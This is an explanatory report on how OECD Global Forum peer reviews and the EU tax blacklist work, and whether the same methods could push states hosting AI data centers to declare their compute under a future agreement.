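# Peer review and tax blacklists as a model for pressing data-center host states to report AI compute

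## Why states outside an agreement matter in tax and in compute

Tax transparency is a government's ability to find out what its residents own and earn abroad. Since 2009 governments have promoted it through peer review, in which officials from some jurisdictions check another's law and practice against a published standard and publish a rating. A jurisdiction is a state or self-governing territory with its own tax law, such as Panama or Anguilla. Since 2017 the European Union has also kept a blacklist of outside jurisdictions it judges non-cooperative, and its member states penalize dealings with them.

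The same method might one day support an agreement on artificial intelligence. Governments that wanted to limit the most powerful AI systems could agree to declare the chips that run them, but the agreement would achieve little if companies could use chips in a state that had not joined. Extending the method to AI chips is still a proposal, while the tax system already exists and there are years of evidence on what it changed.

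### A hidden bank account

Suppose a dentist lives in a country that taxes its residents at 30 percent on their worldwide income. She has 1 million euros on deposit at 4 percent. At a local bank, she pays 12,000 euros in tax on the 40,000 euros of yearly interest, because the bank reports the interest to the tax office. She then moves the money to a jurisdiction whose law forbids banks to reveal their clients' affairs. She still owes the 12,000 euros, but the tax office now relies on her to report the interest, and she doesn't. The only records that contradict her tax return are at a foreign bank that her government has no power to search.

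The foreign tax authority does have power over that bank, or could have it if the law there changed. So the remedy is to get that authority to collect the information and pass it on. The standards for doing this come from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that drafts much of the world's common tax policy. The aim is for tax authorities to be able to "see across borders", in the words of the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*. Authorities can share the information in two ways.

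Under exchange on request, one tax authority answers another's question about a named taxpayer or a defined group. The dentist's tax office could ask for her bank statements, accounting records, or the name of whoever owns a company that holds the account. The OECD standard requires that the information exist, that the local tax authority have access to it, and that the authority hand it over in good time. A jurisdiction can fail any one of these requirements. For example, it might sign every treaty it is offered and still have nothing to send because it never required companies to record their real owners. Even when all three requirements are met, the dentist's tax office has to suspect her before it can ask.

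Under automatic exchange, a tax authority receives data on its residents' foreign accounts without first having to suspect anyone. Every year banks and other financial institutions report the accounts of their foreign clients to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the jurisdiction where each client is resident for tax. The data include the client's name, address, date of birth, taxpayer number, account number and balance. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD developed with the G20 countries in 2014, sets the format. The exchanges now cover 171 million accounts worth nearly 13 trillion euros, according to a summary of the Global Forum's 2025 annual report by RegFollower, a regulatory news service.

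### Why one absentee can spoil the agreement

None of this affects the dentist if her bank is in a jurisdiction that does not participate. If forty banking centers exchange data automatically and one refuses, she can move her deposit to that one by filling out a few forms. The forty will still exchange accurate data, but it will leave out the people they most wanted to find. This is called displacement, the movement of money or activity to a place where the rules do not apply.

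A jurisdiction that stays outside the agreement collects the deposits and fees that members lose, and each remaining holdout can attract more business as others join. The last jurisdiction to join therefore gives up the most by joining. A banking center that has disclosed its account records and lost clients to a rival has good reason to resent the agreement or to delay carrying it out.

This is why officials talk so much about a "level playing field", and why the Global Forum, the body that runs the peer reviews, also reviews non-members that are relevant to its work. Relevance depends on where money could go. The OECD recounts that when automatic exchange began, the Global Forum asked all its members to start by 2017 or 2018 but excused developing countries without a financial center, partly because they posed less risk to the level playing field. It is now doing something similar for crypto-assets.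 RegFollower reports that officials are identifying jurisdictions that host significant crypto businesses so that they can ask them to commit to a new reporting standard. This is about the closest the tax world comes to singling out states because of what is located on their territory.

### Profits in the wrong place

The dentist breaks the law and relies on secrecy, but large companies can often cut their taxes without doing either. Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of 40 million euros in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax. It transfers its trademark to a subsidiary in a jurisdiction with no corporate tax and pays that subsidiary 20 million euros a year to use it. Half the profit is now booked where the company has a letterbox and perhaps one employee, and the tax bill falls from 10 million euros to 5 million.

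The OECD defines profit shifting as tax planning that exploits "gaps and mismatches in tax rules" to move profits artificially to places with little or no tax and little or no economic activity. In the mid-2010s, it estimated that governments lost 100 to 240 billion dollars a year this way, or 4 to 10 percent of the world's corporate income tax revenue. Most of these arrangements were legal, as the OECD's *Ending offshore profit shifting* acknowledges, so more information alone would not have stopped them. Governments also needed common rules on which country a given profit belongs to.

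Some jurisdictions invite profit shifting by offering special tax terms. The EU's test for a harmful tax regime starts with whether a measure taxes some taxpayers less than generally applies in that jurisdiction, for example through a reduced rate open only to foreign-owned holding companies. In 1997 the EU's member states made a political commitment to curb such measures. In 2022 they widened it to cover general features of a tax system, according to the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (business taxation)*. The change matters because a jurisdiction that taxes no companies can attract shifted profits just as well, even though it gives none of them special treatment.

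Besides the OECD, three bodies do most of the work of checking and listing:

- The Global Forum is a group of 173 jurisdictions, hosted by the OECD, whose members review how well each of them exchanges tax information. A predecessor dates from the early 2000s, and the group took its present form in September 2009 after a call from the G20, as the Addis Tax Initiative's *OECD Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* recounts.
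- The Financial Action Task Force, or FATF, reviews and lists countries over money laundering and terrorist financing, which makes it a neighbor of the tax system and a frequent comparison.
- The Code of Conduct Group consists of senior officials from EU member states and the European Commission, who assess non-EU jurisdictions and prepare the twice-yearly revision of the EU list for finance ministers to approve.

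### The same gap in an agreement on chips

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, measured in chips or operations per second. Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of it, and the chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so compute is one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can hope to count. A compute agreement would be a treaty or coalition whose members declare their AI compute and accept limits or checks on it.

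Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how chips might be counted. Governments would report where their chips are. Inspectors would then visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Later chips might instead prove their own location by timing how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Once the chips are counted, a data center could keep a register of what they do and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of development, but they think inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings.

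States outside an agreement matter because companies can use chips there remotely. Suppose a country joins the agreement and its largest AI company declares 100,000 chips. If the company wants to train a model above the agreed limit, it can set up a subsidiary to build a data center in a state outside the agreement, or rent capacity from a cloud provider that already has one there. Its engineers can work over the network without relocating. No chip crosses the home country's border, and the declaration of 100,000 chips remains accurate.

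American officials already treat this as a practical problem for their own chip restrictions. The United States bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop buyers from getting around such limits through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). As EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out, the bureau did not say how much computing had escaped the limits this way. The rule is therefore evidence that the route exists and worries the US government, but much weaker evidence of how much it is used.

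Chips can also physically disappear. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays a CNN report. The investigation is part of a wider inquiry into foreign firms that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. It does not prove that Megaspeed diverted any, but it shows how hard it is for one government to learn what happens to chips in another country.

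The AI company's case resembles the dentist's up to a point. The data center corresponds to the bank, and the company that rents it corresponds to the depositor. But the damage may grow differently in the two cases. A tax haven that attracts 2 percent of the world's hidden deposits causes roughly 2 percent of the loss. If a compute agreement is meant to prevent any training run above a certain size, a single large enough undeclared site could defeat it.

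It is hard to say how many states could host such a site. Scher and Thiergart expect that violators would spread a covert run over many places, and they think inspectors might have to watch clusters of around 5,000 chips, which would make many countries relevant. But they also note that concentrating chips in fewer places, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They allow that no agreement may be necessary for a while if the United States keeps a large enough lead to control the most advanced development through its own law.

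### Whose compute is it?

A host state is the state where a data center is located. The operator, which is the company that runs the data center or sells cloud services from it, may be from another country, and the customer that rents the chips may be from a third. An agreement would therefore need a reporting rule, which sets who must declare how much compute and to whom, and an attribution rule, which sets which state that compute is counted toward.

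Suppose a French company operates a data center in Brazil with 50,000 chips and rents all of it to a Japanese developer. Attribution by territory assigns the chips to Brazil, attribution by operator assigns them to France, and attribution by customer assigns them to Japan. Each rule is defensible. But if Brazil attributes by operator and France by territory, each assigns the chips to the other and neither counts them, even though both report honestly. If they swap rules, both count the chips. Profit shifting exploits the same kinds of gaps and mismatches between tax rules. A host state that reported every chip but followed its own attribution rule could still leave chips uncounted under the agreement.

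Automatic exchange of tax data already contains both kinds of rule. Banks report the accounts they hold, and the information goes to the jurisdiction where the account holder is resident for tax, wherever the bank is.

The American rule of November 2026 also has an attribution rule, though it is part of a unilateral export control. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the details. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. This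 is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard data center model in 2023. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

The rule also singles out host states. The bureau now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are excepted, but their suppliers must file reports instead. The duties Morrison Foerster describes fall on companies. The rule sets no standard for the five governments to meet and no review for them to pass, which is a large part of how it differs from the tax model.

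### No compute agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty or coalition obliges governments to declare their AI compute to each other. The two countries that matter most are the United States and China. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

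Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The main result on AI concerned military use. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. Trump said he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account also does not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

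BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on guardrails for managing AI safety, but the Reuters stories carried by AsiaOne do not contain that wording. Even if the wording is accurate, a general agreement on guardrails falls far short of an agreement to count chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that he did not expect very big progress there.

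Any compute agreement would thus start from nothing, and its first members would face the problem that tax officials faced with the dentist's bank. They would have to find out whether public reviews, a blacklist and penalties could get states that host large AI data centers, but stay outside the agreement, to report the compute in those centers and accept common rules on whose it is.

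## How the Global Forum rates a jurisdiction

Suppose the dentist's tax office suspects her and asks the tax authority in the jurisdiction where she banks for her statements. Whether the office gets them depends on that jurisdiction's laws, its treaties and the officials who handle the request. The Global Forum reviews all of these and gives the jurisdiction one overall rating: Compliant, Largely Compliant, Partially Compliant or Non-Compliant. Governments care about the rating partly because the EU consults it when drawing up its tax blacklist.

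The Global Forum assessed 125 jurisdictions in a first round of reviews between 2010 and 2016. A second round began in 2016 with a stricter standard and is still going on.

### The ten elements

The standard for exchanging information on request has ten elements. The OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes* (2025) groups them under the availability of information (A), access to it (B) and its exchange (C).

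| Element | What the jurisdiction must ensure |
|---|---|
| A.1 Ownership | The tax authority can find out who owns companies, partnerships, trusts and foundations |
| A.2 Accounts | These entities keep reliable accounting records, including invoices and contracts |
| A.3 Banking | Banks hold records of every account, its transactions and its owners |
| B.1 Powers | The tax authority can make anyone who holds the information hand it over, despite bank secrecy |
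| B.2 Safeguards | The rights of the people concerned do not unduly prevent or delay the exchange |
| C.1 Agreements | Treaties or other agreements in force allow effective exchange |
| C.2 Network | The agreements cover every partner that wants one |
| C.3 Confidentiality | The tax authority keeps secret what it receives |
| C.4 Protected information | The agreements respect trade secrets and lawyers' privileged communications |
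| C.5 Exchange in practice | The tax authority answers requests well and on time, and sends good requests of its own |

Even when the records exist, the dentist's tax office can still fail if the law makes the authorities warn her before they pass on her statements, because she then has time to empty the account. The standard permits such warnings, but it requires exceptions for urgent cases and when a warning would probably spoil the investigation.

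The tax office requesting information must also show that the information is "foreseeably relevant" to enforcing its own tax law, which rules out speculative searches of a foreign bank's customer records.

The main change in 2016 was to require jurisdictions to be able to identify beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, trust or account. A company register may show only that one company belongs to another, instead of naming a person. Records must be kept for at least five years, even if the company ceases to exist.

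### From questionnaire to published report

The OECD's *Methodology for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021) sets out the procedure. Two assessors usually carry out a review, and a member of the Secretariat, the Global Forum's permanent staff, coordinates their work. The assessors are public officials from other jurisdictions who have experience exchanging tax information. At least one should know the type of legal system under review.

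Before a review starts, the Secretariat sends a questionnaire to every member of the Global Forum. Members that have dealt with the jurisdiction report how quickly it replied to their requests, how complete the replies were and what went wrong. This is probably the most valuable evidence in the review, since only the tax office that asked knows whether it got what it needed. The public never sees the answers, but the assessed jurisdiction does, so an official who complains about a partner knows the partner will read the complaint.

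The jurisdiction has six weeks to answer a separate questionnaire and provide statistics on how it has handled requests. The assessors review three years of its practice, then visit for about two to four days to meet the officials who answer requests, the regulators who supervise banks and companies, and sometimes private firms or professional bodies such as the bar association. If they cannot meet an important body, they may be unable to conclude that the jurisdiction complies with the standard.

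The assessors do not normally read the requests and replies, because tax information is confidential. When a partner complains that an answer was incomplete and the jurisdiction disagrees, the assessors try to reconcile the two accounts. They can ask for a redacted copy, but if the two governments cannot provide one, this does not affect the rating.

They judge the law before they judge the practice. For every element except C.5, which concerns practice alone, they decide whether the necessary law is in place, in place but in need of improvement, or not in place. Then they grade each element on law and practice together. The OECD's *Note on assessment criteria for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021) defines the grades by the damage that a deficiency does:

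- Compliant means that there is no material deficiency and exchange works.
- Largely Compliant means that a material deficiency has a limited effect on exchange, or that there is too little experience to tell whether exchange works.
- Partially Compliant means that a material deficiency has a significant effect.
- Non-Compliant means that the effect is fundamental, as when a tax authority cannot obtain bank records at all.

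Some jurisdictions receive so few requests, around ten in three years, that there is hardly any practice to judge. The Global Forum can then review their law first and their practice up to four years later. If the law lacks something crucial, the review of practice has to wait, and a jurisdiction that makes no substantial progress within two years is rated Non-Compliant without that review. Regfollower reported that Jordan's first review, in 2025, found essential elements missing because its law did not provide for access to banking information.

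After the visit, the Secretariat writes a draft, and the assessors and the jurisdiction comment on it. The draft then goes to the Peer Review and Monitoring Group, made up of officials from 30 members. New laws count only if they are in force by the day the group first receives the draft for comment, which gives a government good reason to hurry a bill through parliament while the review is under way.

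If the assessors and the jurisdiction agree on the text and nobody in the group raises a substantial objection within four weeks, the group approves the report without discussing it. Otherwise, the group goes through the draft element by element at a meeting. A jurisdiction with a seat in the group can defend itself there, but it takes no part in the decision. All members of the Global Forum then have three weeks to object before the report counts as adopted.

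No single jurisdiction can block a report at either stage, so a government cannot veto its own bad rating. If the members fail to adopt a report, the Secretariat publishes an explanation that names the objectors. Adoption comes about six months after the visit if everyone keeps to the timetable. Businesses and campaign groups can submit information, but they have no formal role.

### Ten grades, one rating

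The overall rating uses the same four grades, and the OECD's note gives rules of thumb for reaching it. Ten Compliant grades should produce an overall rating of Compliant, and one Non-Compliant grade should rule that rating out. Two Largely Compliant grades generally limit a jurisdiction to Largely Compliant overall, and three Partially Compliant grades generally limit it to Partially Compliant. The reviewers may depart from these rules and should give more weight to more important elements.

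Belize's overall rating rose from Partially Compliant in 2023 to Largely Compliant in April 2026. It received five Compliant grades, three Largely Compliant and two Partially Compliant, according to Belize FSC's *Belize Achieves “Largely Compliant” Rating in Global Forum Peer Review* (2026), a press release from the country's financial regulator. The three Largely Compliant grades ruled out an overall rating of Compliant. A third Partially Compliant grade would generally have kept Belize at Partially Compliant.

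Belize itself applied for the new review in December 2023. The OECD (2026) says that Belize has improved its laws and added staff, and that most of its treaty partners had a better experience. But the OECD found that complete accounting information was still unavailable "in many cases". A foreign tax office can therefore get an incomplete answer from a jurisdiction that has passed its review.

The Global Forum published Gabon's report on the same day, and here the OECD explains the grades on the elements that did the damage:

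- **Ownership (A.1):** Partially Compliant, as in 2016. The law has gaps on beneficial owners, and there was no evidence that the authorities enforce it effectively.
- **Accounts (A.2):** down from Compliant to Partially Compliant, for want of detailed information on supervision and enforcement.
- **Banking (A.3):** the same fall, for the same reason.
- **Network (C.2):** down from Compliant to Non-Compliant. Gabon signed the main multilateral treaty on tax cooperation in 2014, but the treaty has never entered into force there, so 140 potential partners cannot send it requests.

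The three Partially Compliant grades would generally have limited Gabon to an overall rating of Partially Compliant. The OECD attributes the lower rating, Non-Compliant, mainly to the missing treaty network. This is sensible because good records are of little use to a foreign tax office that has no legal right to ask for them. Gabon also lost marks on accounts and banking because it had not shown that its banks kept records. No one found that the banks had failed to do so, but the system places the burden of proof largely on the jurisdiction.

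### Jurisdictions that stay outside

Under the OECD's methodology, the Global Forum also reviews non-members, to keep jurisdictions from gaining a competitive advantage by refusing to join or to apply the standard.

Any member can suggest a non-member jurisdiction for review. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group can then propose the review to the Global Forum's Steering Group, and the members approve it in writing. Before the review begins, the Global Forum tells the jurisdiction that it can become a member if it commits to the standard, accepts a review and pays the membership fee. If it declines, it can still answer the questionnaire and host a visit as members do, but it has no say in adopting its own report or anyone else's.

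A non-member can also refuse to cooperate, in which case the assessors write the report from the best information available. They can read published laws and treaties and ask other governments how the jurisdiction handled their requests, but they will struggle to find out whether anyone enforces the bookkeeping rules. The Gabon report suggests that such gaps in the evidence would count against the jurisdiction.

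The OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026) reports that the Global Forum has 173 members and currently treats only three non-members as relevant to the standard. The procedure for reviewing non-members is therefore rarely needed and serves mostly as a threat. A government that expects to be reviewed whether or not it joins has reason to join, because members get a vote.

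### Monitoring after the rating

A rating can go out of date, and the Global Forum plans no third round of full reviews for now. Since 2025 it has relied on "enhanced monitoring", a lighter check that involves no visit and that each jurisdiction should normally undergo every two years. Partner governments comment on their recent dealings with the jurisdiction, and the jurisdiction reports what it has done about each recommendation from its last review. The Secretariat compares the two, a panel of 11 experts advises on difficult cases, and the Peer Review and Monitoring Group decides how far the jurisdiction has carried out each recommendation.

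By June 2026 the Global Forum had finished with 39 jurisdictions, which had 217 recommendations between them. The OECD reports that the Forum considered 69 of these addressed, at least provisionally, and 111 in progress. Another 29 had not been addressed, and the Forum dropped the other 8 as no longer important enough to pursue.

Changing a law has proved easier than making it work. The OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026) shows that jurisdictions had dealt with 28 of their 76 recommendations on law (37 percent) but only 41 of their 141 on practice (29 percent). For 13 of the 28, the Global Forum accepted the new law and immediately issued a new recommendation that the jurisdiction show the law works in practice.

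The hardest problem may be companies that no longer trade or file anything but still legally exist and can own assets abroad. Eight jurisdictions had 16 recommendations about the records of such companies and had resolved none of them.

The Global Forum is following up more closely on 17 recommendations, in 10 jurisdictions, that have gone more than three years without material progress. These jurisdictions must submit a timetable and report every year. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and the Cayman Islands. A persistent lack of progress can lead to a lower rating or a new full review. The Global Forum calls both a last resort, and it had used neither on any of the 39.

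Partners have become more willing to comment. In the 2025 exercise, 53 members sent 803 comments on all the jurisdictions in the first group, up from 150 comments in 2021. The Global Forum has so far analysed the 405 that concern the 39 finished cases. In 70 percent of these comments the partner was generally satisfied, in 17 percent it had no exchange to judge, and in 13 percent it reported at least one problem.

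Most of the problems were things like unanswered emails, which the two governments sorted out themselves. But the comments also showed that Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had become slower to answer since their reviews. The Global Forum would have had trouble learning this without the comments or a new review.

The 39 jurisdictions received 18,493 requests in 2023 and 2024. On average they answered 70 percent within 90 days and a further 14 percent within six months, so about one request in six took longer or was still open. In 74 percent of the cases where they missed the 90-day mark, they told the partner what was happening.

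### Separate reviews for automatic exchange

Automatic exchange needs a different kind of review, because partners make no requests whose handling they could later complain about. Each year a tax office receives a file on several thousand accounts and cannot easily tell which accounts are missing. Much therefore depends on whether banks identify their foreign clients correctly and whether the banks' own government checks that they do.

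The OECD's *Methodologies for the Global Forum’s AEOI peer review processes* explains that the Global Forum looks at both law and practice here too. In the legal reviews and the first reviews of effectiveness, the Secretariat did the analysis itself instead of sending two assessors. According to the OECD, all jurisdictions that apply the automatic standard could then comment on the findings before endorsing them.

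RegFollower reports that 97 percent of the 118 jurisdictions assessed by late 2025 had the necessary law in place, though in some cases it needed improvement. During the reviews, 88 jurisdictions amended their rules. There is less evidence about how well the law works in practice. The Global Forum completed a first desk-based check in 2022 and began a more demanding one in 2023, which examines whether banks and other institutions comply. It is due to publish the results for the first 99 jurisdictions by the end of 2026.

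### Why nine in ten jurisdictions pass

By July 2026 the Global Forum had completed full second-round reviews of how 135 jurisdictions exchange tax information on request. The OECD (2026) reports that 91 percent were rated Compliant or Largely Compliant, 6 percent Partially Compliant and 3 percent Non-Compliant, so about 123 passed and 12 did not. The high pass rate could mean that most jurisdictions have reformed, that their peers grade leniently, or that the standard is easy to meet.

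The figure covers only jurisdictions whose practice the Global Forum has reviewed. It does not yet include Guinea, Montserrat and Niue, for example, because the Forum has examined only their laws. At least 38 of the 173 members have no full rating from this round, so at most 71 percent of all members have passed it. Many of the rest are newcomers or receive few requests and may well pass later.

There is good evidence of reform. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the share of reviewed jurisdictions that passed rose from 88 to 90 percent, according to totals from RegFollower and Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Rated ‘Largely Compliant’*. The number reviewed stayed at 129, and the share rose because Antigua and Barbuda and the Seychelles did better when they were reassessed. Belize and Vanuatu did the same in April. All four reassessments covered both law and practice, so the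 higher ratings reflected more than promises to reform.

But this way of updating the ratings also pushes the pass rate up, because only governments that have improved will ask for a new review. The Global Forum can order a review when a government's compliance has worsened, but it downgraded none of the first 39 jurisdictions it monitored, including the three where it found backsliding. The pass rate can therefore rise while some jurisdictions that passed are getting worse.

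The pass mark is also generous. The 81 jurisdictions in the first monitoring group had 657 recommendations about material deficiencies, or about eight each. Most jurisdictions pass, so a typical passing jurisdiction must have several of these deficiencies. The rules allow this, since a jurisdiction can be rated Largely Compliant overall even if deficiencies in two elements significantly affect information exchange. The 39 jurisdictions that the Global Forum dealt with first had fewer than six recommendations each, while the remaining 42 have more than ten, so the monitoring results published so far probably look better than the final ones will.

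Some passes also rest on very little experience. Gabon was rated Largely Compliant in 2016, although the OECD's *Key Findings* described its practice as "rather new and remains untested". Tanzania got the same rating in July 2026 with limited experience of exchange. Failing a jurisdiction because nobody has sent it a request would be unfair, but a reader who sees only the overall rating cannot tell whether the jurisdiction's system mostly works or whether it is too early to know.

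The Global Forum has failed its own members, even though officials know they will be reviewed in turn. That knowledge may soften the comments that partners send in, but it does not prevent failing ratings. Cyprus and Luxembourg, both EU members, failed in the first round, according to International Tax Review's *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum*. Belize passed in the first round, as the OECD's *Key Findings* on that country record, and then failed in 2023 before it recovered.

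The standard has strict requirements for records but modest ones for almost everything else. Of the 217 recommendations, 99 concern beneficial owners, and jurisdictions had dealt with only 25 of those. But a tax authority can meet the 90-day requirement by sending a progress report instead of the information. None of the ten elements concerns tax rates, so a jurisdiction with no income tax can be rated Compliant, and the standard does not measure how much hidden money anyone finds.

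The most plausible explanation is that jurisdictions have made real reforms and that the pass mark is low enough for them to pass before finishing. Nearly all the reviewed jurisdictions now have most of the laws and treaties that exchange requires, a considerable achievement for any that started from bank secrecy. But a tax office that wants to know whether it can get the dentist's statements, or the accounts of a company she owns, should check the grades for those elements rather than rely on the overall rating.

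## How the EU list works

The Global Forum can publish a bad rating but cannot penalize a jurisdiction for it. EU governments can, and they use the EU's list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes to decide which ones to penalize. The list has two parts. The blacklist, formally Annex I, names jurisdictions that have not met the EU's criteria and have not made or kept adequate commitments to do so. The grey list, Annex II, names those that have promised reforms and that the EU is monitoring.

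The EU list grew out of national blacklists, which the European Commission published together in 2015. *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026), a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls that document "error strewn". The member states then worked out common criteria, and on 5 December 2017 their finance ministers adopted the first joint list, with 17 jurisdictions on the blacklist.

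### Who draws up the list

The Code of Conduct Group, the committee of national and Commission officials, does the preparatory work. Its chair writes to foreign governments and meets their ministers. Tina Humar of the Slovenian finance ministry has been chair since May 2026, according to the Council of the EU. Commission staff send out questionnaires and analyse the answers, but the Commission cannot blacklist a jurisdiction. The European Commission (2025) describes the list as "an intergovernmental process led by the Council", where the member states' ministers meet.

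For the February 2026 revision, a subgroup met on 15 January and the full Group agreed on its recommendations on 28 January. The finance ministers approved them on 17 February.

Ministers used to change the list whenever something happened, six times each in 2018 and 2019. Since 2020 they have revised it at most twice a year, normally in February and October. The accounting firm EY's alert *EU issues revised list of noncooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2026) explains that ministers wanted a more stable list, so that businesses could plan and member states could apply their penalties effectively.

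Because reviews follow a fixed calendar, a country that misses a deadline can stay on the blacklist for another year. Trinidad and Tobago, on the blacklist since 2017, had promised to have its law on automatic exchange ready for the Global Forum's report of autumn 2024, but passed it too late. The Global Forum approved the law in its next annual report, in December 2025, and ministers took the country off the blacklist in February 2026.

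### What the EU checks

The EU screens about 95 jurisdictions outside the EU, according to EY. It has added jurisdictions over time, including Kuwait at the end of 2023, and the Group is still working on indicators for choosing more. The screening criteria cover transparency (1), fair taxation (2) and measures against profit shifting (3).

| Criterion | What the jurisdiction must do | Whose findings the Group uses |
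|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Automatic exchange | Have the necessary law and send data to all 27 member states | Mainly the Global Forum's |
| 1.2 Exchange on request | Earn a rating of at least Largely Compliant | The Global Forum's |
| 1.3 Treaty | Join the main multilateral treaty on tax cooperation, or have an equivalent legal basis | Its own |
| 2.1 Harmful regimes | Offer no special tax terms that the EU considers harmful | Those of the OECD's Forum on Harmful Tax Practices, or its own |
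| 2.2 Substance | If it has little or no corporate tax, require companies that book profits there to have real activity there | Mainly those of the same OECD forum |
| 3.1 Minimum standards | Apply the OECD's minimum standards against profit shifting | Its own |
| 3.2 Country-by-country reporting | Require large multinationals to report their activity in each country, and share the reports | Mainly OECD peer reviews |

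Some criteria apply only to certain jurisdictions. Barbados, for example, used to fall under the substance criterion because it had little or no corporate tax. It introduced a 9 percent tax in 2024, and the Group now checks it for harmful regimes instead. The Group also wants to add a criterion on beneficial owners.

As the table suggests, the EU leaves much of the investigation to OECD bodies, which examine laws and practice. The EU then decides the consequences of a bad result. This saves work and makes it harder for a jurisdiction to complain that the EU invented the standard. But the EU's list can be only as good as the reviews it relies on, including the Global Forum's generous pass mark.

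### From a letter to a listing

When the Group finds a problem, it usually asks the jurisdiction for a written commitment to fix it by a certain date. The commitment must come from a high political level, such as a minister. A jurisdiction that commits goes on the grey list and comes off once it has fixed the problem. If it refuses to commit or fails to do what it promised, EU ministers can put it on the blacklist.

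Brunei's case followed this pattern. The Group found that Brunei exempted foreign income from tax without requiring companies to have real activity in Brunei and without strong rules against abuse. In November 2024, the Group asked Brunei in writing to commit to changing or abolishing the exemption. Brunei agreed in January 2025, and ministers added it to the grey list in February, with a deadline at the end of the year.

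On 7 January 2026, a week after the deadline, Brunei asked for another six months for most of the reform and twelve for the capital gains rules. The Group had seen draft legislation and a timetable, according to the Council of the European Union's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council* (2026). The Group gave Brunei six months for the whole reform and required the capital gains rules to apply retroactively from 1 January. Brunei sent another draft in March but was still on the grey list in October.

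A country that misses a deadline therefore does not go straight onto the blacklist. Türkiye was supposed to exchange data with every member state by the end of 2020 and still does not exchange it with one of them, but it has remained on the grey list since 2017.

### Where the Global Forum's rating comes in

For exchange on request, the EU looks only at the Global Forum's overall rating. In November 2024 the Council of the EU set out what follows from each one:

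- **Compliant or Largely Compliant:** the jurisdiction meets the criterion.
- **Partially Compliant:** the Group asks the jurisdiction to fix the deficiencies and to request an in-depth review within 18 months. An in-depth review is a new assessment by the Global Forum that can change the rating. If the government promises this at a high political level, the jurisdiction goes on the grey list until the result is known.
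- **Non-Compliant:** the jurisdiction goes on the blacklist automatically.

A small difference between two reviews can have large consequences. If Belize had received one more Partially Compliant grade in April 2026, it would probably have failed again and needed another review.

The Global Forum rated Montenegro Partially Compliant in November 2024, and the Group gave the country until the end of April 2025 to make a commitment. Ministers put it on the grey list in October 2025, and it had until 15 August 2026 to request a new review and have the Global Forum grant it.

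The automatic rule for Non-Compliant ratings fits badly with the EU's own description of the blacklist. The Council of the European Union's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* says the blacklist consists of countries that broke their commitments or refused to make any. But a Non-Compliant rating puts a country straight onto the blacklist even if its government is willing to make any commitment the EU wants.

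Since 2025 the Group has also read the Global Forum's monitoring reports, which track jurisdictions between full reviews. If a jurisdiction is not improving or is getting worse, the Group can approach it before its rating falls.

### The two revisions of 2026

In February 2026 ministers took Fiji, Samoa, and Trinidad and Tobago off the blacklist and added Vietnam and the Turks and Caicos Islands, which left ten jurisdictions on it. They also removed Antigua and Barbuda and the Seychelles from the grey list, because both had earned Largely Compliant ratings in January.

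Samoa and Fiji both finished just in time. Samoa, on the blacklist for more than eight years, abolished its special regime for offshore business on 20 January, eight days before the Group settled its recommendations. Fiji, on the blacklist since March 2019, signed the multilateral tax treaty on 15 January, the day the subgroup met. The dates suggest that the revisions work as deadlines even for governments long on the blacklist, although both countries missed many earlier ones.

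On 9 October ministers moved Panama and Vietnam from the blacklist to the grey list and removed Belize from the grey list. Eight jurisdictions remain on the blacklist. The table shows when each one's current listing began, according to EY, and the grounds for it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026), which ministers adopted in February.

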